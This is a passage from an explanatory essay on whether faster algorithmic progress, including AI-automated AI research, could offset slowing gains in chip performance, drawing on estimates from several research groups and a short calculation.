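
Some evidence indicates that a new method can speed up progress without a matching increase in the growth of training compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and reasoning models probably explain most of the change. However, their procedure often detected accelerations in simulated data that contained none, so the evidence is only suggestive.

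### Can better software replace better chips?

The strongest version of the argument that better software can make up for slower chip progress comes from the research organisation Forethought. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and the better software they produce makes them better researchers. If each round of improvement makes the next one faster, AI could become far more capable without any new hardware, and a slowdown in chips would no longer matter.

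Whether this happens depends on the returns to research. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles efficiency, and fades out if efficiency less than doubles. According to Epoch AI, estimates of these returns fall both above and below this threshold. The newsletter's higher estimate of algorithmic progress makes an acceleration more likely, but scale-dependent gains make it less likely, since the improved methods would deliver their full benefit only with more compute. The newsletter's author leans towards compute being a strong bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues' model can't help settle the question because it excludes such a feedback loop by assumption.

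Making up for slower chips would require much less than an explosion. If hardware gains fall from 40% to 20% a year, algorithmic gains have to rise only from 3-fold to 3.5-fold to keep the cost of a fixed capability on the same path:

3 × 1.4 ÷ 1.2 = 3.5

Developers might achieve this by moving researchers from hardware problems to algorithms, by producing better training data or by automating more of their research. But if progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute as closely as the slowdown model assumes, slower chips would reduce the gain to 2.6-fold. Both figures are well within the range of current estimates, so existing measurements can't show which is more likely.
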